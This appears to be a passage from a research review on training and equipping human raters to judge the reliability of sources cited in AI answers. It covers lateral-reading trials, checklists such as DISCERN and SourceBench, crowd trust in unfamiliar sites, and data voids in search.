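*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) evaluated MediaWise for Seniors, an online course, during the 2020 US election. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) tested a much shorter intervention. The researchers showed people a pop-up with tips on lateral reading and click restraint, offered them money for a correct answer, or did both.

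| Trial | Participants | Training | Random assignment? | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues | 271 trained and 228 untrained high school students | Six lessons of 50 to 60 minutes over three months | Unclear | End of the semester |
| Breakstone and colleagues | 87 college students | Four one-hour modules | No untrained group | End of the five-week course |
| Brodsky and colleagues | 136 trained and 94 untrained college students | Six class sessions and three homework assignments | No, but the same instructors taught both groups | About two weeks after the last lessons |
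| Moore and Hancock | 143 trained and 238 untrained older adults | One hour online | No, the trained group had signed up for the course | Immediately |
| Panizza and colleagues | 2,384 and 3,003 adults in two experiments | A pop-up, a bonus or both | Yes | Immediately |

It is unclear whether the district trial used random assignment, because its abstract describes a "matched/control design", while Stanford's announcement, *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), calls it a randomized experiment. In the trials without random assignment, the people who took the training may already have been more motivated or more skilled than those who didn't.

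### More tabs or better verdicts

Students in the nutrition course had to decide whether a website that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change was trustworthy. Before the modules, 3 of the 87 left the site to check it, and 2 of those correctly questioned its credibility. Afterwards, 67 left the site, but only 36 of them correctly questioned its credibility. The other 31 trusted the site or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

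The trial had no untrained group, but practice with the test is unlikely to explain a change from 3 students to 67. The modules had used only examples about nutrition, so the improvement also carried over to a new subject. The number of students who mistakenly took a .org address as a sign of reliability fell from 23 to 7.

One of the successful students found that Exxon had funded the site and wrote that this "automatically" raised flags about its reliability. The funding was a fair reason for suspicion in this case, but a rater who always reasons this way would also reject sound information from companies.

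Students in the district trial doubled their scores, according to Andrews, but still earned only half the possible points. The researchers had first piloted the lessons with 441 students at another school. They concluded from the pilot that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and spent more of the time on lateral reading.

In the civics course, trained students both searched and reached the right verdict on 14% to 44% of attempts, depending on the type of problem, compared with about 1% for untrained students. The scoring exaggerates this gain because the top score of 4 required a search as well as a correct verdict. A student who correctly distrusted a page without searching could get no more than 2, so the 1% leaves out untrained students who were right without searching. Even with this scoring, 39% of the trained students never earned a 4 on any of the four problems.

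Fendt and colleagues criticize studies that score people on whether they used the strategy they were taught. They cite as an example *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), a study of middle and high school students. In some of these studies, someone who reached the right conclusion without using the strategy would get the lowest possible score. This kind of scoring shows whether people learned the method, but not whether it made their verdicts more accurate.

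People's own reports of whether they check sources are not very reliable. Before the civics lessons, students said they used lateral reading somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% of them searched and reached the right verdict on at least one of four problems. In the second experiment by Panizza and colleagues, between 13% and 22% of the people who said they had used the techniques had never left the page. A developer who wants to know whether raters look up sources would do better to log their searches.

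### Whether trained people still trust good sources

Training can help people catch more unreliable sources just by making them more suspicious of every source. Suppose an answer cites 100 sources, 90 of them reliable. If a rater catches 3 more of the 10 unreliable sources after training but also rejects 9 more of the reliable ones, the rater makes 6 more mistakes than before.

A student who had learned only to distrust sources could have done quite well on the test in the district trial. At least four of its tasks used a source that deserved doubt, such as an unattributed photo or an article with a conflict of interest. In two others, students compared a good source with a bad one.

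The lessons were more balanced. In *Online Supplemental Materials for Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg and colleagues include a lesson that begins with the website of the Against Malaria Foundation. The site looks unpromising, with a .com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. The teacher points out these features, then asks students to look up the organization. They find a well-respected charity that the evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective.

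The lesson's next example is a tweet from Joseph Mercola, a physician with more than 280,000 followers. When students look him up, they learn that he sells dietary supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him about illegal health claims. Surface cues are misleading in both cases, so students practice both raising and lowering their trust in a source.

The civics trial tested students on falsehoods and on surprising but true material, such as a news story about a school district that armed its students with rocks. But the published scores combine results for good and bad sources within most problem types, so they don't show whether students came to trust the good ones more or less.

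Moore and Hancock did measure the two separately. Before and after the course, older adults judged three true and three false news headlines.

| Headlines judged correctly | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| True | 52% | 88% |
| False | 75% | 82% |

The people who took the course had started out too suspicious, and most of their improvement came from believing more true headlines. The untrained group only went from 55% to 57% overall. The trained group had chosen to take the course, so they may have been more motivated, but the results were similar when Moore and Hancock compared them only with the 80 untrained people who said they would be interested in taking it.

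The test was in one respect easier than a rater's job, because the fact-checking site Snopes had already investigated every headline. Anyone who searched for a headline had a good chance of finding the answer, and trained people said they had researched 71% of the headlines, up from 4%. A rater who looks up an obscure page will rarely find that someone has already checked it.

Moore and Hancock describe a contrasting trial by Guess and colleagues in the United States and India, in which training made people better at recognizing false news but also more likely to call true news false. Whether training makes people more discerning or just more suspicious therefore seems to depend on the course.

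A 2025 trial included in Fendt and colleagues' analysis had participants rate three credible and three untrustworthy sources, so rejecting everything would not earn a good score. The researchers also found that lateral reading lessons had larger effects when trainers gave tailored guidance than when everyone received the same materials.

### Prompts and pay

People may already know how to check a source but not bother. Panizza and colleagues tested this by separating advice from motivation. Each participant saw one Facebook-style post linking to an article about climate change, COVID-19 or nutrition. They rated how scientifically valid the post was and could leave the page to look things up. Participants were paid £0.70, and those in the bonus groups got double if they were right.

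In the first experiment, about 78% of people were right without the pop-up or the bonus, and neither clearly changed that figure. Many participants knew the sources and went by reputation. Two of the posts covered the same scientific article in similar words, but 91% of people judged the BBC News version correctly, compared with 77% for the *Daily Mail* version. Among those who saw the pop-up, 7% used both lateral reading and click restraint on a trusted source, compared with 20% on an unknown one.

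The second experiment therefore used sources that most people didn't know. Half of the posts were valid, so someone guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Group | Correct verdicts | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| No pop-up or bonus | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Pop-up | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Bonus | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Pop-up and bonus | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

The pop-up increased searching more than the bonus did but improved accuracy less. Its effect on correct verdicts was too small to distinguish from chance, although it slightly improved a finer score that also counted how confident people's ratings were. This is the strongest evidence that more searching doesn't automatically produce better verdicts, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and scored verdicts separately from searches.

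Panizza and colleagues suggest that money made people more motivated and attentive, which fits the extra time they took. Most people read the pop-up for only about 11 seconds, so we can learn little from its weak effect about what several hours of lessons can do.

Raters are usually paid for finishing the work, since nobody has established the right answer in advance. A developer could pay a bonus for accuracy only on sources that someone had already investigated carefully. The bonus would also teach raters to match the developer's verdict, including any mistakes in it.

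### How long the gains last

None of the five trials tested people months after the training. The longest clear gap between training and testing was about two weeks, in the civics course. Fendt and colleagues name only three of their 64 studies that included delayed tests, and say they can't assess how well the gains last.

It is unclear how much training people need. Courses that ran over many sessions had an average effect of 0.46, compared with 0.38 for a single session and 0.37 for just watching a video or reading a prompt, but those differences weren't significant. The comparison may also make short training look better than it is relative to long courses, because researchers often test people right after a video but long after the early lessons of a course.

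Practice might help people retain the skill. Civics students who attempted more of the homework did better on the final test, though they may just have been more diligent. Unwanted effects of training can fade. Moore and Hancock cite a study by Basol and colleagues in which training against misinformation made people more skeptical of both true and false news. A week later, only the added skepticism of false news remained.

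Raters who score answers for months would be unusually easy to follow up after training. A developer could mix sources known to be reliable or unreliable into their usual work and check whether raters trained in January still judge them better in June.

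## Checklists for rating information quality

To get raters to judge sources by the same standard, a developer can give them a checklist, a fixed set of questions about a source, each with a rating scale. WebGPT's printed procedure had a single line about trustworthiness, so two labelers could disagree about a page just because they were looking at different things. A checklist should prevent some of those disagreements, but raters who agree about a page can still be wrong.

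Researchers assess checklists for agreement and validity. *Agreement* is how closely different raters' scores for the same source match. *Validity* is whether the scores measure what people use them to measure, which for cited sources is mainly whether the content is accurate. Medical papers often use "reliability" to mean agreement between raters, not the accuracy of the source.

### Four common checklists

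Many teachers and librarians use the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). In *Fact-Checking in an Era of Fake News*, Hall, Well and Emery (2021) classify checklists with these five criteria as vertical reading and warn that some misleading sites are convincing enough to pass them.

*DISCERN* is a longer questionnaire from the late 1990s for leaflets and articles about medical treatments. Raters answer 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, then give an overall mark. Eight questions concern whether the publication can be trusted, including whether its sources are clear and it is balanced. The other seven concern the treatments, including their risks and what would happen without them.

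The JAMA benchmarks, named after the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, are much shorter. *Misinformation of COVID-19 on the Internet* explains that a website gets one point each for naming its authors and their credentials, giving references, disclosing its ownership and funding, and dating its content.

With the HONcode seal, readers didn't have to apply the criteria themselves. The nonprofit Health on the Net Foundation certified health websites that followed eight principles, including authority, attribution of sources and financial disclosure. Certified sites could display the seal and had to renew it every year. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023) quotes the foundation's notice that it could no longer maintain the service and would close it on December 15, 2022. The Australasian Menopause Society, which had held the certificate for 17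 years, states on its *HON Affiliation* page that its site still follows the principles, but the foundation no longer checks.

### How far raters agree

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of pages credible. If they picked those pages at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they instead agree 84% of the time, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. DISCERN's developers used a weighted kappa, which counts a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

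*DISCERN* (1999) presents a questionnaire for rating the quality of written health information and reports the results of testing it. Rees, Ford and Sheard (2002) later tested the questionnaire on leaflets about prostate cancer. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Principles for Health-Related Information* (2025), Kusama, Takahashi and colleagues had doctors apply it to Japanese YouTube videos about breast cancer treatment.

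| Study | Raters | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DISCERN* | The expert panel that developed it | Information on three conditions | 0.53 |
| *DISCERN* | 15 health information providers | Leaflets from 19 self-help organizations | 0.40 |
| *DISCERN* | 13 members of self-help groups | Leaflets from 19 self-help organizations | 0.23 |
| Rees and colleagues | 2 raters | 31 leaflets | 0.65 |
| Kusama and colleagues | 6 breast cancer doctors | 60 videos | 0.45 |

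By a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The self-help group members probably most resemble raters without medical training, and their agreement was near the bottom of the fair range. The 73% agreement between WebGPT's labelers works out to a kappa of 0.46. Those labelers were choosing between two answers, which is a different task, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a long questionnaire doesn't guarantee unusually consistent verdicts.

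### Whether accurate pages score higher

*The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) states that DISCERN can't assess the accuracy of a publication's evidence, "as this would require checking against other sources". DISCERN is meant to be usable on its own. Researchers have nevertheless used it to measure the accuracy of AI answers, including in *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* and *Large language models and child mortality*.

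In *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information*, Walji, Sagaram and colleagues (2004) tested whether similar criteria could identify dangerous pages. They collected 150 websites about ginseng, ginkgo and St. John's wort from ten search engines, and one researcher recorded which of 15 criteria each site met. Two clinically trained reviewers, who saw the pages without names or logos, found that 38 sites contained statements that could physically harm someone who acted on them, such as advice to take too high a dose.

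| Criterion | Harmful sites that met it | Other sites that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Names an author | 29% | 27% |
| Provides references | 37% | 36% |
| Makes its sources clear | 82% | 62% |
| Describes an editorial review process | 13% | 4% |

None of the 44 statistical tests met the researchers' threshold for significance. The two criteria that came closest, clear sources and editorial review, were more common on the harmful sites, though with so many tests this could be chance. Walji and colleagues had chosen the 15 criteria because raters could apply them consistently, with kappas above 0.6, but they found no evidence that the criteria help identify harmful sites.

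A page can be inaccurate without being dangerous, so the result might not hold for accuracy in general. In earlier work on breast cancer websites, the same team found preliminary evidence that sites meeting more criteria were less likely to contain false statements.

The six doctors in the YouTube study also judged whether each video's main claims were accurate and whether they could cause harm. The kappa between these judgments and their DISCERN scores was only 0.27, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.48, even though the same doctor gave both, which should if anything have increased agreement. Some of the mismatch arises because DISCERN also measures completeness, so an accurate video that leaves out side effects should get a low score.

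Evidence on the HONcode seal is mixed. Nădăşan, Gasparik and Măruşteri (2023), in *Is “Health on The Net” Certification a Reliable Indicator of Quality?*, compared the seal with accuracy scores for 1,040 Romanian and English pages. On the English pages, the seal was not associated with accuracy (p = 0.886), but it was associated with more complete information. On the Romanian pages, it was associated with accuracy (p = 0.018), but this result is fragile because only 1.1% of those pages, at most 11, had the seal. *The Readability and Quality of Web-Based Patient Information on Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* says that many studies have linked the seal to accuracy, and *Pelvic vein embolization* cites one such study, by Fallis and Fricke.

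### A false page that scores 74 out of 75

A page can do well on DISCERN while giving bad advice. For example, an invented group called the Ear Health Alliance publishes a page on treatments for blocked ears. It recommends ear candles, which are hollow cones of waxed fabric that people put in their ear and light at the other end. The page claims that the flame sucks out the wax, but ear candles don't remove earwax and can cause burns.

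| DISCERN questions | What the page contains | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: aims and relevance | An opening box that accurately describes what the page covers and who it is for | 5, 5, 5 |
| 4–5: sources and dates | A reference to a dated paper after every main claim | 5, 5 |
| 6: balance | Calm sections on candles, ear drops and rinsing, but no outside review of the page | 4 |
| 7–8: further help and uncertainty | Links to two patient groups, and a note that experts disagree about candles | 5, 5 |
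| 9–11: how treatments work, benefits and risks | The suction story, a claim that eight in ten people hear better, and a warning about burns | 5, 5, 5 |
| 12–13: no treatment and quality of life | A note that wax often clears by itself, and advice on coping with muffled hearing | 5, 5 |
| 14–15: choices and shared decisions | Advice on who should choose drops instead, and questions for a pharmacist | 5, 5 |

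The total is 74 out of 75, and an overall mark of 5 would be reasonable. The references are real papers about earwax, but none tested candles. Raters following DISCERN's hints look for references beside the main claims and for some means of checking them, and they can do both without opening the papers.

The page also gets all four JAMA points, because it names a doctor, lists its references, gives its dates and says that the Alliance is an independent charity. In fact, a candle manufacturer runs the Alliance. A rater using the CRAAP test might notice that the page is unreliable, but only if the "accuracy" criterion prompts them to look for the claim in other sources.

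A publisher can earn a high DISCERN score deliberately. Charnock recommends the checklist to authors as well as readers, so anyone can write a page by working through its questions. A hospital notice that says only "Don't use ear candles. They don't work and can burn you" would get a 1, the lowest rating, on many of those questions. That is fair if the goal is to help patients compare treatments, but a rater who treated the low score as evidence against the notice would wrongly reject it.

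### Google's manual for paid raters

Google has its search raters use a checklist that requires lateral reading. It had about 16,000 contract raters in 2023, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Google uses the combined ratings to evaluate and improve its ranking systems, but no single rating changes a page's position in search results. The current manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long and dates from September 11, 2025.

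Raters who assess a page's quality first check whether it is deceptive or harmful, which earns the lowest rating. They then consider its content, what the site says about itself and what others say about it. Google calls the "About us" page a starting point and tells raters that "reputation research is required for all PQ rating tasks", where PQ means page quality. The instructions for this research are specific:

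1. Find the site's homepage and, if someone else created the content, identify that person or organization too.
2. Search for the name while excluding the site's own pages. For IBM, the search is `ibm -site:ibm.com`.
3. Look for news articles, Wikipedia entries, expert recommendations and other information that the company didn't write.
4. Check that those sources are qualified to judge. For a health site, raters should go by what medical experts think of it.

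The second step would have helped Historian K in her failed search on minimumwage.com by removing the site's own pages from the results, though not pages from the organization's other websites.

One of Google's examples is a store that sells children's jungle gyms and looks fine, but a search turns up a news article about financial fraud and many reviews from people who sent money and received nothing. Someone who rated only the store's own pages could have missed this.

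Google also tells raters that when a search finds little or nothing about a small website's reputation, this "is not indicative of high or low quality", and they should pay extra attention to everything else. The retired food microbiologist's homemade page wouldn't lose marks just because nobody had written about it.

A rater checking the ear candle page who searched for the Alliance would find its connection to the manufacturer only if someone had already reported it. But Google also wants health pages to be consistent with well-established expert consensus, and a search for ear candles would quickly show that this page isn't. The drawback is again the time this takes, since Google tells raters to spend a few minutes on a page's main content alone.

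### SourceBench, a checklist for AI citations

SourceBench, the February 2026 benchmark with eight scales from 1 to 5, partly follows Google's manual for raters. Jin and colleagues cite the manual's advice on researching reputation as the basis for their domain authority scale, but their AI grader works from a page's text and metadata and doesn't search for what others say about the site. The grader automatically gives any .gov or .edu address a 5 for domain authority, whereas Google tells raters to check even government and university pages for harm.

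Jin and colleagues asked 12 systems 100 questions and graded the 3,996 sources the systems returned. The grading uses eight scales and gives a total out of 100. Relevance, accuracy and neutrality each count one and a half times as much as each of the other scales. The table shows five of the systems. Gensee and Tavily are AI search tools.

| System | Total | Factual accuracy | Layout clarity | Share of sources also in Google's first five pages |
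|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 4.77 | 4.02 | 16% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 83.4 | 4.51 | 3.63 | 30% |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.43 | 3.34 | 28% |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 4.22 | 3.75 | – |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 4.07 | 3.33 | 55% |

GPT-5 came first on six of the eight scales, and Tavily came last overall. Jin and colleagues conclude that the best AI systems find good sources that an ordinary search would rank low. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Gensee, which came third.

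In SourceBench, layout clarity counts two-thirds as much as factual accuracy. A page full of pop-ups makes information harder to verify, as Jin and colleagues argue, but it doesn't make the information wrong. DISCERN's developers left layout out, partly because a well-presented publication isn't necessarily accurate. SourceBench's grader isn't given the layout and instead looks for signs of advertising in the extracted text. One of its worked examples gives a *PCMag* laptop review 2 out of 5 because the word "advertisement" keeps appearing.

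The ear candle page would also score well here, even if the grader recognized that its claim is false. With 1 for accuracy, 3 for domain authority because the site is unknown, and 5 on everything else, the page would score 83.2, which is higher than the average for 10 of the 12 systems.

To check the grader, Jin and colleagues compared its scores with the average of the two graduate students' scores on 45 pages. The grader was off by an average of 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. The reported error is above half a point for relevance, freshness and ownership, although Jin and colleagues say it stays within half a point on every scale.

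Even a small error would be weak evidence, because Jin and colleagues used the same 45 pages to choose the examples that guide the grader, and it may do worse on new pages. Average scores are also close to 4 on most scales, so a grader that gave every page a 4 might come fairly close to the students' scores. Unlike kappa, the average error doesn't correct for this. Jin and colleagues don't report how closely the two students agreed with each other.

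A better test on new pages could show that the grader applies the scales as the students do. Finding out whether the students were right about which pages were accurate would still require someone to fact-check a sample of the pages and compare the results with the scores.

SourceBench compares source scores with answer correctness only once. On 20 factual research questions, systems whose sources scored higher for accuracy also tended to answer correctly more often. But the comparison covers only nine systems, the best of which got 18% right, and the published table pairs their results on those 20 questions with source scores averaged over all 100 questions.

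### Where checklists help

A checklist makes it easier to see why raters disagree. If two raters give a page different scores, they can find the question they answered differently, and the checklist's developer can make it clearer. When raters in earlier work by Walji and colleagues agreed poorly on 10 of 22 criteria, the team defined each criterion, reduced the number of possible answers and specified where on a site to look. Agreement was then acceptable on 15 of the 22. Agreement also matters for accuracy, because when two raters give opposite verdicts on the same page, at least one is wrong.

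Checklists are also easier to learn than lateral reading. Teachers who tried Hall and colleagues' lesson on lateral reading said some students became confused or frustrated and gave up. Many of these teachers normally used checklists and were reluctant to drop them, because checklists gave novices something concrete to follow. Hall and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and choosing early examples that reveal its limits.

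Checklists work best when the rater already knows where a source comes from. DISCERN's developers tested it on leaflets from major national self-help organizations, so there was no doubt about who had produced them. If a rater knows that a respected hospital wrote a leaflet, they can use DISCERN to find out that it is out of date or doesn't mention a treatment's risks. If the publisher is unknown, a high score may show only that somebody prepared the page carefully.

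## Sources the rater has never heard of

A source can be credible even if the rater has never heard of it. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey cited in *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* (Peterson and Allamong, 2022), the average American hadn't heard of 31% of 30 prominent news outlets. A quick search often solves the problem. For example, a rater who doesn't know the American Academy of Pediatrics can find out what it is in seconds.

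A niche source is harder to judge because the rater doesn't know it and can find little independent information about it. It may be sound, like the retired food microbiologist's page on storing rice, or unsound, like the Ear Health Alliance's page on ear candles. It may also be too new to have a record. Peterson and Allamong give the example of the "Denver Guardian", a website with no ties to Denver that someone created a few months before the 2016 US election. It published a false story about Hillary Clinton that many people shared. An honest local newspaper founded in the same month would have had just as little history to check.

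### Trust in unfamiliar news sites

Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested whether social media companies could use ordinary people's opinions to rank news sites. For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, they surveyed 1,010 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 970 through the survey company Lucid. Participants saw the names of 60 news sites, said which they recognized, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. About a third of the sites were mainstream outlets. The others were hyperpartisan sites, such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and fake news sites, which publish blatantly false stories.

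Democrats and Republicans disagreed mainly about mainstream outlets. According to MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*, Democrats in one of the surveys gave mainstream outlets an average of 2.9 and Republicans 2.3, while both gave the other two groups between 1.7 and 1.9. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the parties equally, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact checkers.

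The correlation between the public's ratings and fact checkers' ratings is less impressive than it looks. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) quotes the researchers' explanation that it came largely from everyone rating hyperpartisan and fake sites very low. The two groups disagreed much more about which mainstream outlets were better.

The survey result also describes the average opinion of a crowd, whereas a developer may have only one or two raters look at a source. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) repeated the survey with 984 people and 89 sites, and the average ratings again correlated with the fact checkers' at about 0.87. Mainstream sites scored 0.74 points higher than the others. But whether a site was mainstream explained only about 8% of the variation in individual ratings, so one person's rating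 is much weaker evidence about a site than the crowd's average.

### How good niche sources get rejected

Participants in the repeat survey recognized only 30% of the sites, and they overwhelmingly distrusted the ones they didn't know. Their trust in the sites they did know varied widely. Much of the crowd's apparent skill came from recognizing well-known sites. When Epstein and colleagues adjusted for recognition, the advantage of mainstream sites fell from 0.74 points to 0.34.

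"The default is to not trust," Rand told Nieman Lab (2018). This default worked well in the surveys because most of the unfamiliar sites the researchers chose were hyperpartisan or fake, and there was no category for small, accurate sites. Epstein and colleagues warn that reputable but little-known sources would probably get unfairly low ratings.

Suppose a rater rejects all 70 of the unfamiliar sources in a model's answers. If only 10% of them are reliable, the rater wrongly rejects 7 and correctly rejects 63. If 80% are reliable, the rater wrongly rejects 56 and correctly rejects only 14. Nobody has measured what percentage of the unfamiliar sources cited by AI models are reliable. It is probably much higher than in the surveys, which took many of their source names from lists of known fake news sites.

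Hiring more raters won't solve this. If raters' random errors are independent, the expected squared error of their average rating is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias they share, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their individual errors, and $n$ is the number of raters. If everyone rates an unfamiliar site one point too low on average, and individual errors have a standard deviation of one point, a single rater's expected squared error is 2. With 25 raters it falls to 1.04, and no number of raters can bring it below 1.

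Pennycook and Rand found that crowd ratings became much less accurate when they left out people who didn't recognize a site. *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2019) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans who knew the hyperpartisan sites trusted them at 0.45, compared with 0.40 for mainstream outlets they knew. Rand's explanation is that most of the people familiar with a fake news site like it. A food scientist who knows the microbiologist's page through work is a different case, so a developer who uses only raters familiar with a source would need to ask how they know it.

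### Seeing the page as well as the name

The surveys showed people only the name of a site, but raters can also read the page. Peterson and Allamong tested what happens when people can read it in five experiments, using surveys of 6,042 and 5,068 Americans. They first asked people which outlet they would like to read, and people chose familiar outlets 35% of the time and unfamiliar ones 9% of the time.

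The researchers then randomly assigned people to read an article under a well-known name, the same article under a little-known name, or no article. The little-known outlets included partisan local websites, invented newspapers and RT, which the Russian government funds. On average, the article moved opinions by 0.11 standard deviations under a well-known name and by 0.10 under a little-known one. Afterwards, 74% of those asked could pick the name from a list, so the effects weren't similar simply because people had missed it.

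Peterson and Allamong suggest that people judged the unfamiliar outlets more favorably than in Pennycook and Rand's surveys because their names sounded like newspapers. "Texas Business Daily" inspires more trust than "angrypatriotmovement.com". In one experiment, 35% of people said they had heard of a newspaper the researchers had made up.

Raters are more like the people who were assigned an article than those who chose one, because the model has already picked the source. They may therefore reject a reliable source with an odd name or accept an unreliable one with a respectable name. However, the experiments measured changes in political opinion, and people might be more critical if asked to judge the source itself.

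### When searching makes people believe false articles

Raters can search for more information about an unfamiliar source, but this can backfire, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five experiments, they asked Americans to judge whether the central claim of a popular news article was true, and told some of them to search online first. They used the most common verdict among six professional fact checkers as the right answer.

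The table shows how much searching raised the chance that people called an article true, in percentage points.

| Study | When and how people judged the articles | False or misleading articles | True articles from low-quality sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication, with and without searching (separate groups) | +5.7 | +10.5 |
| 2 | Within 48 hours, before and after searching | +7.1 | +8.1 |
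| 3 | Three to six months later, before and after searching | +6.6 | +11.5 |
| 4 | COVID-19 articles within 72 hours, before and after searching | +6.7 | +8.5 |
| 5 | Within 72 hours, with and without searching on Google (separate groups) | +10.7 | +23 |

In study 1, the figure for false articles rose from about 30% to 36%. In study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

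The last column shows that searching also raised belief in true articles from low-quality sites, by at least as much as it raised belief in false articles. It therefore led people to accept some true articles they would have wrongly rejected, but also some false ones. Whether searching helps overall depends on how many of the unfamiliar pages are accurate. It had little or no consistent effect on belief in true articles from mainstream outlets, which most people already believed.

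The fact checkers often disagreed (kappa = 0.42). When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict didn't depend on a single fact checker, the effects were in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

One smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, had the opposite result. In it, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information, and their average rating of how believable the content was fell from 2.5 to 2.1. The subject alone can't explain why the results differ, since Aslett's fourth study was also about COVID-19.

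### Data voids

To find out why searching backfired, Aslett and colleagues recorded participants' Google results in study 5. They scored the news sites in those results using ratings from NewsGuard, whose journalists and editors assess news sites. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching was linked to more belief in false articles among people who got at least 10% of their links from unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This doesn't prove that the search results changed their minds, because different kinds of people may write different searches.

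These people may have encountered *data voids*, which are searches that return few results, or mostly unreliable or irrelevant ones. A data void can form because mainstream outlets haven't covered a story, fact checkers haven't checked it yet, or low-quality sites copy each other. Publishers can also create one deliberately by repeating an unusual phrase and encouraging readers to search for it.

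One false article in study 5 warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" returned unreliable news sites, while 63% of searches for "engineered famine" did. About 9% of all searches about false articles were just the article's headline or web address. Of those, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. With the original article excluded from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%.

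*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 765 of these searches. People who ended up rejecting a false article had made more searches on average (1.8 compared with 1.5) and used fewer words from its headline. Someone who already doubts an article may be less inclined to borrow its wording, so better searches may be partly a result of doubt. In searches simulated with a language model, weak first searches improved when the model rewrote them using the titles and summaries in the results. Encouraging real people to search better had a limited effect.

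An AI model's answer may repeat distinctive phrases from the page it cites. If a rater pastes a sentence from the answer into a search engine, they could therefore find that page and copies of it, and mistake them for independent support.

Google used to warn people about some data voids with a banner above the results. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million searches that people had recommended on social media. In October 2023, 0.021% of them brought up a banner about low-quality results. By September 2024 none did, although many of the searches that had once triggered a banner still returned poor results. The researchers' model classed 0.44% to 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids, depending on when they ran the searches. Data voids were uncommon even in this sample, but a rater who encounters one probably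 won't see a warning.

### Why the fact checkers' searches worked

Searching helped the fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study but misled many of Aslett's participants. Aslett's participants had limited guidance and were judging a claim, and searching for that claim could turn up other sites repeating it. Checker A instead looked up the organization behind minimumwage.com. Historian K searched for the site's own name without success, which was more like pasting in a headline.

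The age of a claim seems to make little difference. Aslett's third study used the same articles as the second, but several months later, when fact checkers and journalists had had time to respond. Searching still raised belief in the false articles by almost as much as it had in the second study.

A rater's skill can't help much if nobody has written about the source or the claim. Other people had already investigated the organizations in Wineburg and McGrew's website tasks, but often nobody has investigated a niche source. Even among the professionals in Aslett's first study, the most common verdict on 16 of 155 new articles was "could not determine."

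The tasks also differed. Checker A only had to find out who was behind a website, while Aslett's participants had to decide whether an article was true. A rater can find out who is behind a website and still not know whether an article on it is true.

### Outside ratings and fact-checking tools

A developer could give raters expert scores for websites so they don't have to investigate each one. NewsGuard scores news sites on nine criteria for transparency and journalistic practice. Robertson and colleagues instead used domain quality scores published by Lin and colleagues in 2023. The conspiracy site Infowars scored 0.05, compared with an average of about 0.78 for the sites in the search results.

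Scores like these can help a rater spot an unreliable site they have never heard of, but only if the site has been scored. According to Elsweiler and colleagues, just 30% of the pages in Aslett's search results had a NewsGuard score. A homemade page about storing rice is unlikely to have one because it isn't a news site. Raters shouldn't treat a missing score as a bad one, or they will reject the same niche sources that people already distrust for being unfamiliar.

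A score for a whole website also doesn't show whether a particular page is right. Searching for a fact-check of the claim avoids that problem, but there often isn't one. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) tested Google's search tool for fact-checks on 1,000 false claims about COVID-19, and it returned results for 15.8% of them. Different wordings of the same claim often brought up different results, so more than one is worth trying.

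Epstein and colleagues propose having people rate individual articles without seeing where they came from, then averaging the ratings for each site. This would stop raters from rejecting an article because of the site's name, but it would hide useful information about who wrote it. A polished false article could still get high ratings. The method is therefore best suited to claims that raters know enough to judge.

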